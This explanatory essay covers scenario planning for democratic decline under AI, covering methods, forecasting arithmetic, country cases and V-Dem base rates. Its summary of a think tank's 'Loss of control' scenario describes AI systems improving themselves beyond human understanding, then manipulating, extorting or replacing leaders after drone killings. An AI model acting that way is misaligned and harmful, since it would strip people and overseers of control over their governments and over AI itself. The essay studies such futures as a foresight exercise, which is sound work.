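# Scenario planning for democracies under AI: weighing gradual degradation, capture and sudden shock

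## What scenario planning is, and three ways a democracy can decline

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several coherent accounts of how events could unfold, then ask how a policy, an investment or a constitution would fare in each. Military analysts developed the method early in the Cold War, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted it around 1970, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). For a democracy, planners describe how the country could lose free elections or independent courts, early enough for someone to act. Describing a route is different from estimating how likely it is, and much of the disagreement about scenarios comes from confusing the two.

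### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, such as that the economy will grow by 2% or that a coup has a 1% chance this year. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, with or without a probability. A forecast of growth is wrong if the economy shrinks. A scenario isn't wrong just because the events it describes don't happen, since it is judged by whether its readers found a weakness in their plans.

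According to the management magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, began in the late 1940s to tell short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He had no record of nuclear wars to study, so he invented cases. *The Use of Scenarios*, published by the Hudson Institute, which Kahn later founded, says that one purpose of scenarios is to provide artificial case histories that partly make up for the lack of real ones. It also responds to the objection that scenarios may stray so far from reality that they mislead. It argues that analysts do not use scenarios to predict, so critics should attack particular bad scenarios rather than the method. This only partly answers the objection, because a vivid story can make an event feel likely whatever its author intended. The text also concedes that scenarios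 may not help with the possibilities they leave out.

Pierre Wack brought the method into business. Since 1965, Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They work while conditions stay the same but fail at turning points, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but output fell by 1.8%.

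Wack's first attempts failed too. His team in France combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, to get four scenarios. Managers could not use these, or a later set of four for the world oil market, because the scenarios only put numbers on doubts that everyone already had. It helped to separate the uncertain from what Wack called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, we know that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. For a democracy, the dates on which judges' terms expire are predetermined, but whether a government will obey a ruling it dislikes is uncertain.

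Shell tried scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973, and the method became famous because the oil crisis came that same year. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archive, treats the story of Shell's foresight as partly myth. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to promote a future in which oil companies prospered, and notes that the first batch went to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. A 2013 Harvard Business Review account of Shell's planners also says that prediction was never really the purpose. Shell's experience is therefore weak evidence that scenarios anticipate events better than forecasts do, but fairly good evidence that the people who write scenarios choose which futures their readers consider.

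Governments are divided over scenario planning. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, tells civil servants that forecasting models project past trends by assuming a system keeps working the same way, so they become less reliable over longer periods, when the system may change. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from a slowdown in AI progress to a runaway acceleration, against which departments can test their policies. It does not assess how likely each one is. In the United States, by contrast, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) abolished its Strategic Futures Group in August 2025. The group's main task was a report on global trends every four years. Axios, in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), reported that the group would be eliminated entirely. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses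 the group of pushing a partisan agenda in its draft for 2025, but outsiders cannot judge the accusation because the fact sheet quotes nothing from the draft.

AI raises the question for democracies now because it is arriving during a decline that began without it. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The report comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries by surveying experts. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that AI now affects elections, public deliberation, government services and social cohesion, and brings both opportunities and threats to each. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks of around twelve hours about half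 the time. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. Cheap manipulation and surveillance could wear institutions down. Concentrated ownership could give a small group control over them. A seizure of power would also need fewer accomplices if software could do work that soldiers and officials might refuse to do. None of this shows that AI has yet brought down a democracy. Analysts are in roughly the same position as Kahn, planning for a danger without past cases to count.

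### What a democracy has to lose

Nord and colleagues define an electoral democracy as a country that holds free, fair and recurring elections in which all adults can vote, parties compete on reasonably level terms, and the winners actually hold power. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines the electoral and liberal features in one score from 0 to 1, though scholars disagree about how far such scores can support the conclusions people draw from them. A country can lose its liberal features and keep its elections. *The “Regimes of the World” data*, from Our World in Data, describes two types of regime that fall short of electoral democracy. In an electoral autocracy, several parties run but the vote is not free and fair. In a closed autocracy,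 citizens cannot choose either their government or their legislature in multi-party elections.

Two statistical measures, the base rate and the annual hazard, help quantify the risk of democratic decline. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable cases. An annual hazard is the chance that the event happens this year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers observe democracies for 1,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year) and see 20 coups. The base rate is 20 per 1,000 country-years, which suggests an annual hazard of 2%. If that hazard stays constant, the chance of at least one coup in a given country over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

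Nord and colleagues classify 44 of 179 countries, about a quarter, as declining. Most of the 44 have been declining for some time, and only ten were new to the list in 2025, so these figures do not mean that a healthy democracy has a one-in-four chance of starting to decline next year.

### Three trajectories

A trajectory is the route by which a democracy declines. The three trajectories differ in how fast the change comes and who holds control afterwards.

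Gradual degradation is decline through many steps, none of them decisive, without any one group gaining lasting control. Courts grow slower and more timid, newspapers close and the legislature stops questioning the government, but the government can still lose an election and hand over power. In a capture, parliament, the courts and other institutions continue to operate in their usual form, but a narrow group has lasting control over what they decide. The group may be a party, a family, an army or a company. A sudden shock is a break in democratic rule within days or months, such as a coup, open-ended emergency rule or a self-coup, in which an elected leader unlawfully seizes powers that belong to other institutions.

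| | No group gains lasting control | A narrow group gains lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Over years | Gradual degradation | Capture |
| Within days or months | Sudden shock that soon collapses | Sudden shock that installs new rulers |

Degradation and capture are hard to tell apart while they are happening. When a government packs a court, nobody can be sure which of the two is under way. ESPAS's *What future for democracy in Europe?*, a paper from the joint foresight network of the European Union's institutions, argues that democracy in Europe erodes mostly by gradual hollowing out. It puts executive aggrandisement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, at the centre of this process. The same steps can lead to either degradation or capture, the table's upper cells. The outcome is degradation if the leader loses the next election and the successor repairs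 the damage, and capture if the leader has made losing almost impossible.

One route can also lead to another. Erosion can make a coup easier, because a president who has spent years promoting loyal generals and judges faces fewer people who can refuse. A coup can complete a capture by removing the last officials who held out. Even a failed coup can complete a capture, because it gives the government a pretext for taking more power, as ESPAS notes of political violence in general.

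### A rule for counting

One country can pass through all three trajectories, so an analyst who counts outcomes needs a rule to avoid counting the same decline twice. The analyst can choose a country, a start date and an end date, and set a threshold for each trajectory. They then record the first threshold the country crosses, and whatever follows as a separate entry. A coup after years of erosion becomes "gradual degradation, then sudden shock". If the country crosses no threshold by the end date, the analyst compares its democratic quality with its level at the start date. A substantial rise counts as improvement, and anything else as no lasting change.

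Every possible history now has exactly one of the five outcomes as its first entry, so a forecaster's five probabilities must add up to 100%. In an invented example, she might give 12% to gradual degradation, 4% to capture, 2% to sudden shock, 12% to improvement and 70% to no lasting change. If she then raises capture to 10%, she must lower the other probabilities by a total of six percentage points. If the list left out improvement and no lasting change, she could raise the probabilities of all three dangers at once without noticing.

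The rule gives the first event priority over the last because which event is last depends on when the analyst stops looking. The drawback is that the first threshold a country crosses may matter less than the next one.

### Questions that events can answer

Thresholds need exact wording. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of American democracy collapsing in 2025 at 30%, without defining collapse. According to Nord and colleagues, whose account other scholars contest, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy that year, and the index of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third. They also find that the electoral parts of its democracy remained stable. Pessimists and optimists could reasonably disagree about whether this was a collapse, so nobody could check the forecast against what happened.

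The remedy is to fix resolution criteria in advance. These are the rules that decide whether an event has happened. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, did something similar when it reduced its AI scenarios to nine yes-or-no parameters and gave most of them a measurable threshold. For instance, an international safety agreement counts only if it is binding and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China. But another parameter requires a method that "robustly ensures" that AI systems share their developers' goals, and two honest readers could disagree about whether a method does that.

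Here is one question for each trajectory. The numbers in the questions are illustrative, and other values would work as well if the forecasters agree on them beforehand.

- Gradual degradation: in any year from 2027 to 2031, will the country's Liberal Democracy Index stand at least 0.10 below its value for 2026, before the country has met the criteria for capture or sudden shock? All values come from the edition of the data that V-Dem publishes in 2032, and each counts as of 31 December.
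- Capture: between the start of 2027 and the end of 2031, will one party or alliance, on its own votes alone, rewrite both the election law and the rules for choosing the highest court's judges in its own favour, appoint judges under the new rules, and still govern after the next national election? Three constitutional lawyers, whom the organisers name in advance, decide by majority. The date of the capture is the day on which the rewriting and the first appointments are complete; the election only confirms it.
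- Sudden shock: in the same period, will anyone use force, or the threat of it, to remove the head of government or to keep the legislature or the highest court from meeting, for at least seven days in a row? The answer is also yes if the executive issues decrees with the force of law, beyond the review of any court, for more than 180 days. Two of three international news agencies (Reuters, Associated Press and Agence France-Presse) must report the facts.

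Some of these details prevent mistakes. V-Dem recalculates every past year in each new edition, so a forecaster who took the 2026 score from one edition and the 2031 score from another might measure a revision instead of a decline. The first question also depends on the size of the fall rather than a change of category, because a small change in score can move a country into a different category. Our World in Data gives the example of Zambia, which was once reclassified from electoral autocracy to electoral democracy when its score barely rose above 0.5. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, who devised the categories, mark such borderline countries as uncertain, but a yes-or-no answer can't record that uncertainty.

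### Four cases

Hungary after 2010 counts as capture. The Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament that year, enough to change the constitution alone. By the end of 2011 it had passed a new constitution and a new election law without opposition votes, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and chosen the new judges itself. In 2014, under the new rules, it kept its two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote, and it governed until 2026. The date of the capture is less certain, because the court kept striking down some of the government's laws until about 2013, when the party's appointees became a majority. An analyst who dates the capture to then may find that the index had already dropped by 0.10, and would have to classify the case as "gradual degradation, then capture".

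Turkey went through all three after 2013. When prosecutors opened corruption cases against people close to the government in December 2013, the government removed many police officers and prosecutors, then tightened its hold on the body that appoints judges. It did not yet have lasting control, since the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in June 2015 and regained it only at a second election that November. The first entry is therefore gradual degradation. In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup, which failed overnight. The government responded with two years of emergency rule and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decrees that the Constitutional Court declined to review. That meets the criteria for a sudden shock, though the shock was the government's response rather than the coup attempt. Capture was in place by 2018. Voters had approved constitutional amendments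 in a 2017 referendum that concentrated power in the presidency, and President Erdoğan had won the first election under them. The first entry stands only if the index had fallen by 0.10 before the emergency began. Otherwise, it changes to sudden shock.

Myanmar in 2021 is the clearest of the four cases. On 1 February, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained the president and Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader of the governing party, and the army's commander took power. The generals cited an emergency clause in the constitution, which is why the question about shocks is whether force was used, regardless of whether the act was lawful. It is unclear how much democracy there was to lose, because the 2008 constitution had already reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, enough to block any amendment. The second entry is also uncertain, since the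 army has held elections, from December 2025, without the party it overthrew. If the new parliament only ratifies what the generals want, Myanmar will have reached capture through a coup, with its institutions later restored in form only.

South Korea in December 2024 counts as no lasting change. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on the evening of 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly. Early the next morning, 190 of its 300 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after he had declared it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Because the episode fell far short of the seven-day threshold, a forecaster who had given a sudden shock a 1% probability would score well, even though soldiers had broken into the parliament building. Analysts who want to learn from near misses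 should record attempts separately, using separate criteria.

Two kinds of decline fit the rule badly. One is a fast decline with no single point of rupture. Nord and colleagues call the speed of the American decline in 2025 unprecedented in modern history, yet they describe measures that accumulated over a year, with no single week in which the legislature or the courts stopped meeting. Unless it met the test for capture, a decline of that kind would count as gradual degradation despite its speed. The other is capture by someone who never runs for office. A company whose software drafts a ministry's rules, ranks its cases and advises its minister could come to control much of what the ministry decides. The capture question, as worded above, would still resolve no if every judge and election official had gained their post through a proper procedure.

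## How scenarios are built, and whether they should carry probabilities

Planners have to imagine how a company could capture a ministry before they can check whether one has. They have four main methods for building such scenarios: the two-axis matrix, the futures wheel, morphological analysis and cross-impact analysis. Only cross-impact analysis produces probabilities. Three recent studies relevant to AI and democracy used versions of the other methods, and none is presented as a prediction.

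### Two axes, four futures

To build a two-axis matrix, planners list the forces that could change the outcome and rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. They keep the two that rank highest on both counts. Each becomes an axis with opposite ends. Crossing the axes gives four quadrants, and planners write a story for each.

Suppose a parliament's planning team builds four scenarios from two variables, the ownership of advanced AI (a few firms or many) and the independence of the courts (strong or weak). With weak courts, ownership by a few firms leads to a capture scenario, while ownership by many leads to one in which the government buys surveillance tools cheaply and no judge restrains it. The two scenarios with strong courts are milder, though one of them may consist largely of litigation.

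The method is quick, and people remember four stories easily. But it leaves out anything not on an axis, which in this example includes the army, the economy and every foreign power. It also fails when the axes move together. If a few rich firms can pressure judges, strong courts will seldom coexist with concentrated ownership, so one quadrant describes a world that hardly ever occurs. The four stories may also be useless to managers, as Wack's first ones were at Shell.

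Planners can add a third axis. Henson (2023), in *Nudges from Abroad*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, asked how China could use AI and data tools to nudge the United States away from liberal democracy around the federal elections of 2032. His axes are the maturity of digital surveillance and AI, China's aggressiveness in using them, and the strength of American liberal democracy. Three axes make a cube with eight corners, but Henson wrote only three stories, each set at a point inside the cube. In the first, which he calls the status quo, China presses a company to temper what an employee says in public. In the worst case, AI-driven nudges slowly radicalise a woman, and a foreign adversary then does the same on a massive scale. In the third, where democracy is healthier, an entrepreneur sells consumer products in China, and the Chinese government uses that business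 to demand user data from his internet media company.

Labels like these encourage readers to treat the status quo as the forecast and give little thought to the other two scenarios. The third axis is also somewhat circular. Henson wanted to know what would happen to American democracy, but he assumed part of the answer by setting its resilience low in the worst case.

### The futures wheel

To make a futures wheel, a group writes a single change in the middle of a sheet of paper, draws a ring of its direct consequences, then a ring of what follows from those, then a third. This produces a large number of consequences, many of which contradict one another. Planners sort them into sets that could occur together, and each set is the outline of a scenario.

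The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) built a study of EU democracy in 2050 on this method. Dujardin, Goran and colleagues (2026), in *Futures of EU democracy*, went through more than a thousand signs of change that the ESPAS network had gathered over sixteen months. They kept 62 and grouped them into nine emerging issues under three challenges:

- Citizens' support for democracy: changing values and lifestyles among the young, new social groups that seek representation, and new ways for authorities and citizens to communicate.
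- The quality of institutions: forms of citizenship beyond the nation state, the growing popularity of technocrats (unelected experts in government), and liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or delegate their votes, here with AI's help.
- The impact of AI: AI that facilitates political debate, AI that stands between politicians and voters at elections, and people's attempts to regain control over algorithms.

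The team held three workshops, one for each challenge, and participants drew a wheel for every issue. The study reports that over 80 experts took part, while EU Policy Lab's *The future of democracy* (2025), a short account from the JRC's own foresight unit, reports nearly 90. On the wheel for AI at elections, one path led from more personal political messages to greater involvement of young people and then to direct votes on policy. Another led to shrinking parties and an apathetic "zombie society". Participants voted for the outcomes they most and least wanted and traced the events that would lead to each. The team then looked for outcomes that recurred across the wheels and combined those that fitted together. At a final workshop, about 50 experts worked out who would make decisions in each future and how five invented citizens would fare.

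This produced four scenarios. In AI-facilitated direct democracy, citizens receive daily requests on their wearable devices to vote, and can automate their votes or delegate them to somebody they trust. Parties matter less, and tired citizens may leave policy to the most vocal. In citizen pushback, people who distrust technology companies and unresponsive governments set up self-governing communities, some of them off-grid. Central governments become unstable, and a few fringe movements organise armed groups.

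In the technocratic overreach scenario, parties that cannot agree on coalitions begin appointing experts to executive posts in the late 2020s. The experts govern well at first. Elections continue but matter less and less, parliament defers to ministers who know more than its members, and like-minded experts fill the courts. In the Big Tech power grab, governments short of money come to depend on technology companies for digital services, and the companies buy large amounts of state debt in the 2040s. By 2050 citizens vote on proposals that the companies have chosen, using tokens the companies hand out according to a social score.

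A wheel does not show how strong its links are. If each link holds half the time, a consequence in the third ring follows in only one case out of eight, but it is drawn the same way as one in the first ring. The JRC's experts voted on which outcomes they wanted, not on which they expected. For the nine issues, Dujardin and colleagues deliberately picked developments that run against present trends, because they hoped to find opportunities. As a result, no wheel started from the simplest possibility, that today's pressure on courts and legislatures continues.

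### Morphological analysis and its consistency check

Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties than a matrix. Planners list the parameters that could shape the future, give each a few possible values and write out all the combinations. They then compare values in pairs and strike out every combination that contains an impossible pair. The remaining combinations are consistent outlines that planners can turn into stories.

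The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose this method for its AI scenarios because it wanted more than two dimensions. Its team began with 25 parameters and dropped those that mainly drive the others, such as a global recession, and those that mainly follow from them, such as job losses. The nine yes-or-no parameters that remained make 2⁹ = 512 combinations, whereas all 25 would have made more than 33 million. The team then looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude. One exclusion, which removes a quarter of the combinations, is an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot automate AI research. Neither government would be likely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings.

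The team published four such exclusions, which together leave 210 of the 512 combinations. That is still far too many to write up, so the team grouped them by similarity and relevance into ten outlines. The consistency check cut the number by a little more than half, and the team's own judgement then cut it by a factor of about twenty.

The team excluded some scenarios for reasons other than consistency. It left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, which it said were not unlikely but were less relevant to policymakers. A reader who took the remaining scenarios for the full range of plausible futures would therefore expect too much misuse.

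The check also depends on exact wording. Under another rule, one developer cannot be at least a year ahead of all its competitors while America's lead over China is narrow, unless there is an international agreement. This makes sense if a narrow lead means less than a year, as it does in the team's list of parameters. But the rule's explanation defines a narrow lead as at least a year, which would make the two conditions compatible.

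The most serious limit is the choice of parameters, because scenarios can differ systematically only in what the parameters describe. None of the nine parameters is about courts, legislatures or the transfer of power. Elections appear only in the definition of misuse, which includes AI persuasion that changes an election outcome by more than 3%.

### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s for events that make one another more or less likely. A panel estimates how likely each event is, and then how likely it would be if each of the others happened. The analyst checks whether these estimates are consistent with one another and calculates the probability of every combination of events.

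Take two events in one country before the end of 2031, with invented numbers. Event A is that one party wins two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Event B is that parliament enlarges the highest court and the governing party fills the new seats. The panel puts A at 0.4. It gives B a chance of 0.3 if A happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Then:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18

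If the same panel has also said that P(B) is 0.35, it contradicts itself, because P(B) is a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.1 and must lie between them whatever the probability of A. The panel can lower its estimate of P(B) to 0.18, or keep 0.35 and change another estimate. For instance, it could raise P(B given A) from 0.3 to 0.725, but that is a very different view of what a party does with a large majority.

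Other contradictions are harder to spot. A stated P(B) of 0.25 lies within the permitted range, but it requires P(A) to be 0.75, and the panel put P(A) at 0.4.

Once the probabilities are consistent with each other, they give a probability for every combination of events. In this example, the probability is 0.12 that both events happen, 0.28 that only A happens, 0.06 that only B happens, and 0.54 that neither happens. For a longer list, a computer can run through the events thousands of times in random order, adjust the probabilities of the remaining events after each one, and count how often each combination appears.

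The method demands a lot of the panel, because ten events need ten probabilities and 90 conditional ones, and few people can give the ninetieth as much thought as the first. The panel's estimates can also be wrong even if they are consistent with each other. The panel usually considers events two at a time, so it can miss a case in which a party packs the court only if it has both a large majority and a friendly press.

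### Which declines the scenarios cover

CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings, and sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates it. In Plateau, AI stops improving much and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few American firms control capable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). In Diplomacy, governments cooperate on safety, while in Arms race they compete for military advantage. In Take-off, AI systems improve themselves until people can no longer follow what they do.

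| Study | Gradual degradation | Capture | Sudden shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dujardin and colleagues (EU, 2050) | Citizen pushback, in part | Technocratic overreach; Big Tech power grab | None |
| CFG (world, mostly to 2032) | Decentralised mayhem, in part | Silicon blackmail, in part | Loss of control, by AI systems |
| Henson (United States, around 2032) | Pressure on speech through an employer | None by a domestic group | Worst case, in part |

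The JRC's set is strongest on capture. Its technocratic overreach scenario fits the definition closely, since elections, parliament and courts all survive while a small group makes the decisions. The set contains no sudden shock, partly because Dujardin and colleagues chose 2050 as their horizon so that their stories would not need an implausibly rapid transformation of society. This is reasonable for changes in values or citizenship, but a military coup can shut down a parliament within hours.

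The CFG ending closest to capture is Silicon blackmail. Five American AI firms divide up the market, and those still operating in Europe threaten to leave unless the EU weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses, and within weeks the firms begin to pause their services. Europe suffers heavily, but its institutions still make their own decisions, so the attempt at capture has not succeeded by the end of the story. Decentralised mayhem, one of the Plateau endings, has some elements of degradation, as cyberattacks disrupt municipal governments and people stop trusting digital news. Another element appears in Arms race, where the United States runs a secret AI project known to about 200 people and congressional hearings reveal almost nothing about it.

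Loss of control, an ending of Take-off, is the clearest sudden shock in any of the sets. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours. Emergency elections follow, and the new leaders all push the same policy, because AI systems have manipulated, extorted or replaced the people in charge. In the terms used here, this is a shock that leads to capture, with AI systems as the narrow group.

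Henson covers the danger of a foreign state working through companies and private data, which the other two studies treat only in passing. His worst case comes closest to a sudden shock, and he concludes that American democracy may be as vulnerable to physical as to ideological attack.

None of the three studies centres a scenario on an elected leader or a general who uses AI to seize power. This is not evidence that such a seizure is unlikely, because Henson asked about China, CFG varied the behaviour of AI developers and great powers, and the JRC looked for slow changes in society. A government that relied on these scenarios alone would prepare for experts, technology companies and foreign powers, but not for its own president using AI to seize power.

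### The dispute over probabilities

The planners who followed Wack's approach became known as the intuitive-logics school, because they build scenarios by reasoning about causes rather than by calculation. Most of them refuse to attach probabilities to their scenarios. They argue that managers who are told one scenario has a 60% chance will plan for it and stop reading the others, so the exercise becomes the single forecast it was supposed to replace. They also point out that nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the chance of something new, so a figure would make a guess look more precise than it is. And since no set of four scenarios covers every possible future, percentages that add up to 100 would mislead.

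These are serious objections, and the recent studies are consistent with them. Dujardin and colleagues describe their scenarios as extremes rather than probable futures. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and study the decisions that lead to it.

Critics reply that planners judge likelihood anyway, without saying so. CFG's team discarded combinations it considered implausible, and a headline conclusion of its scenarios is that futures without AI disruption are "unlikely". The JRC's experts thought it less plausible that people would give up their digital devices for analogue ones. If a study leaves out probabilities, readers supply their own, often by counting scenarios. Henson lists among his findings that China succeeds in changing American democracy in two of his three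 scenarios. But he chose the three, and adding a fourth would have changed the proportion to two or three out of four, even if nothing in the world had changed.

A government also has a limited budget, so it cannot prepare equally for technocrats, technology companies and assassin drones. However it divides the money, it treats some dangers as more pressing than others. That decision depends on how harmful each danger would be as well as how likely it is, but officials who never state their probabilities cannot debate them or discover that they were wrong.

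Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides distinguish a single story from a class of stories. Silicon blackmail requires, among other things, that the US president issues a particular order in early 2027, that two firms suspend their European operations, that five firms quietly divide the market, that the remaining ones threaten to leave Europe, and that the Commission refuses to yield. If each of these five events had a generous 60% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the full story has dozens more details, with dates. Each added detail can only lower the probability, even though it tends to make the story more believable. The intuitive-logics school is right that a percentage for a whole story is close to useless, because the correct figure is almost zero for every story in the set.

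A broad class of scenarios may be probable enough to matter even if each detailed story in it is not, because its probability is the total for all the ways it could come true. One such class is that by 2035 a few technology companies will have lasting control over what at least one EU government decides. That would be true if Silicon blackmail continued until Brussels gave in, if companies bought up a state's debt, or if they gained control in any of the many ways nobody has written down. Historical rates and causal arguments also help in estimating the probability of a class, although they can hardly settle whether an order will come in early 2027 or late 2028. Scenario planners should therefore assign probabilities to broad classes and use detailed stories to show what those classes might include.

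### Breaking a scenario into early events

Even a forecast about a broad class of scenarios may take decades to check. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by J. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposes a compromise. Planners would still write scenarios, because forecasters can only answer questions that somebody has thought to ask. From each scenario, planners would then draw a cluster of questions about the near future, whose answers would indicate which scenario the world was moving towards. Forecasters would put probabilities on these questions and be scored on what happened.

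Technocratic overreach, for example, begins with unelected experts in executive posts. Forecasters could ask whether, on 31 December 2029, at least four EU countries will have a prime minister who has never held elected office. For the Big Tech power grab, they could ask whether any EU government will let a private platform run a binding public vote by that date. Neither event would be a disaster, and either could happen in a healthy democracy. Each is useful as a warning sign only if it is more likely when its scenario is developing than when it is not.

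The arithmetic is the same as in the cross-impact check. Suppose a forecaster gives the broad class of technocratic futures a 10% chance. She thinks the event about prime ministers has a 60% chance if Europe is heading towards such a future and a 20% chance if it isn't. The total probability of the event is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, of which 0.06 comes from technocratic futures. If the event happens, she should raise her estimate from 10% to 0.06 ÷ 0.24, or 25%. If it doesn't happen, she should lower it to about 5%. If she had thought the event 60% likely in either case, her estimate would stay at 10% whether or not it happened.

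Many events in scenarios are uninformative in this way. On the JRC's wheel about control over algorithms, wider use of AI and a new regulatory framework are milestones on both the path to a more equal society and the path to a divided one, so an observer would learn very little from seeing a law passed. The paths differ in whether the law serves the public and can adapt, which is much harder to turn into a question with a clear answer.

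CFG's numbers show both the promise of the method and this difficulty. To make its scenarios comparable, the team estimated how AI systems would score each year on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that compares AI systems with human experts. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. For the end of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 1.21, the same value the team had given Take-off, its most extreme scenario. Policymakers who had dismissed Take-off as science fiction could have learned that ordinary forecasters expected its first step. But the team's other fast scenarios had similar values for that year, so the score could help distinguish fast progress from slow, but not an arms race from a loss of control.

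Some of the dated claims can already be checked against evidence. In the Plateau scenario, AI agents lose track during long tasks. By early 2026, the best systems could complete some twelve-hour software tasks, which counts against that assumption, but only partly, because AI also does best in coding in this scenario. A reader who had started with a stated probability for slow progress could now revise it.

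The compromise has one weakness that scoring cannot remove. A forecaster's predictions about the prime ministers of 2029 can be checked against events, but her estimate for 2050 depends on her judgement that unelected prime ministers make technocratic rule more likely, which cannot be checked for many years.

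## How often democracies have declined slowly, been captured or broken suddenly

The first evidence for how likely each scenario is comes from how often it has happened before. Researchers have counted slow declines and coups for decades, but nobody has a comparable count of captures. Even the best records support very different estimates, depending on what counts as a failure and which countries are compared.

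### How V-Dem detects a decline

V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 experts, most of whom were born or live in the main country they rate. They answer questions, mostly on scales from 0 to 4, such as how heavily the government censors the media or whether the legislature would investigate an unlawful act by the executive. A statistical model combines their answers into scores, each with a margin of error. The scores feed into the Liberal Democracy Index and its electoral component, the Electoral Democracy Index, which covers the right to vote, clean elections, elected officials, and the freedoms of expression and association.

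Nord and colleagues identify declining countries by first looking for any year in which the electoral index falls by more than 0.01. If further falls bring the total above 0.1 within several years, they count the whole run as an episode of autocratization, meaning a substantial decline in democratic quality from any starting level. They treat smaller changes as noise. For example, a country that starts at 0.70 and loses 0.03 a year has lost 0.09 after three years and is not yet listed. In the fourth year the loss reaches 0.12, and V-Dem lists the country and dates its decline from the first year.

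This caution makes recent counts provisional. Cambodia joined the list of 44 declining countries only in 2025, although its decline is dated to 2015. V-Dem has raised its count for 2021 since first publishing it, to a record 50, so the apparent improvement since 2021 may disappear as later data come in.

The list also combines countries where soldiers seized power, such as Myanmar, Mali and Niger, with countries where elected governments weakened institutions step by step, such as Greece and Hungary. A country can leave the list because it has become a stable autocracy, as Russia and Turkey have. Of the 11 episodes that dropped off the list in 2025, Nord and colleagues consider only four to be good news.

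The rate at which new episodes of decline begin is a better base rate than the number of countries in decline at one time. Nord and colleagues report 105 episodes in 75 countries over the past 25 years. With about 175 countries under observation, that is 105 episodes in 4,375 country-years, or 2.4% a year. The true rate is somewhat higher, because those country-years include years when a country was already in decline and could not begin a new episode. The figure also covers autocracies that became harsher, so it is only a rough guide to the risk for a democracy.

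### The American decline

The United States fell from 0.75 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and from 20th to 51st in the world. It now counts as an electoral democracy, although the margin of error on its score still overlaps with the liberal category. Much of the fall came from weaker legislative constraints. The index for these went from 0.86 to 0.61 because experts thought Congress unlikely to question or investigate unlawful acts by the executive. Nord and colleagues find only six larger one-year falls anywhere in the world since 2000. Five came from military coups and the sixth from the Tunisian president's self-coup.

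The electoral parts of the index stayed stable partly because V-Dem's experts reassess most aspects of elections only in years that have one. The 2025 scores for those aspects therefore describe the vote of November 2024 and can't show whether American elections have survived the changes of 2025. The congressional elections of November 2026 will provide the first new evidence.

### How large is the global decline?

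Nord and colleagues' report includes a dissenting commentary by four of V-Dem's five principal investigators. They stand by the data, including the American scores, but think the report overstates the global decline. The average Liberal Democracy score across countries fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and the change was not statistically significant in 175 of 179 countries. The report's more dramatic figures weight countries by population, which puts democracy back at its 1978 level, whereas the unweighted average is back at its 1995 level. Both figures are correct, because the average person has lost more democracy than the average country. A forecaster estimating one country's risk should use the unweighted figures, which count India and Botswana equally.

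*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) found that the share of countries that were democracies was at or near its all-time high on several measures. On V-Dem's measure, the share had slipped from 56% in 2010 to 52% in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was 49% (87 of 179 countries), which weakens this part of Treisman's case.

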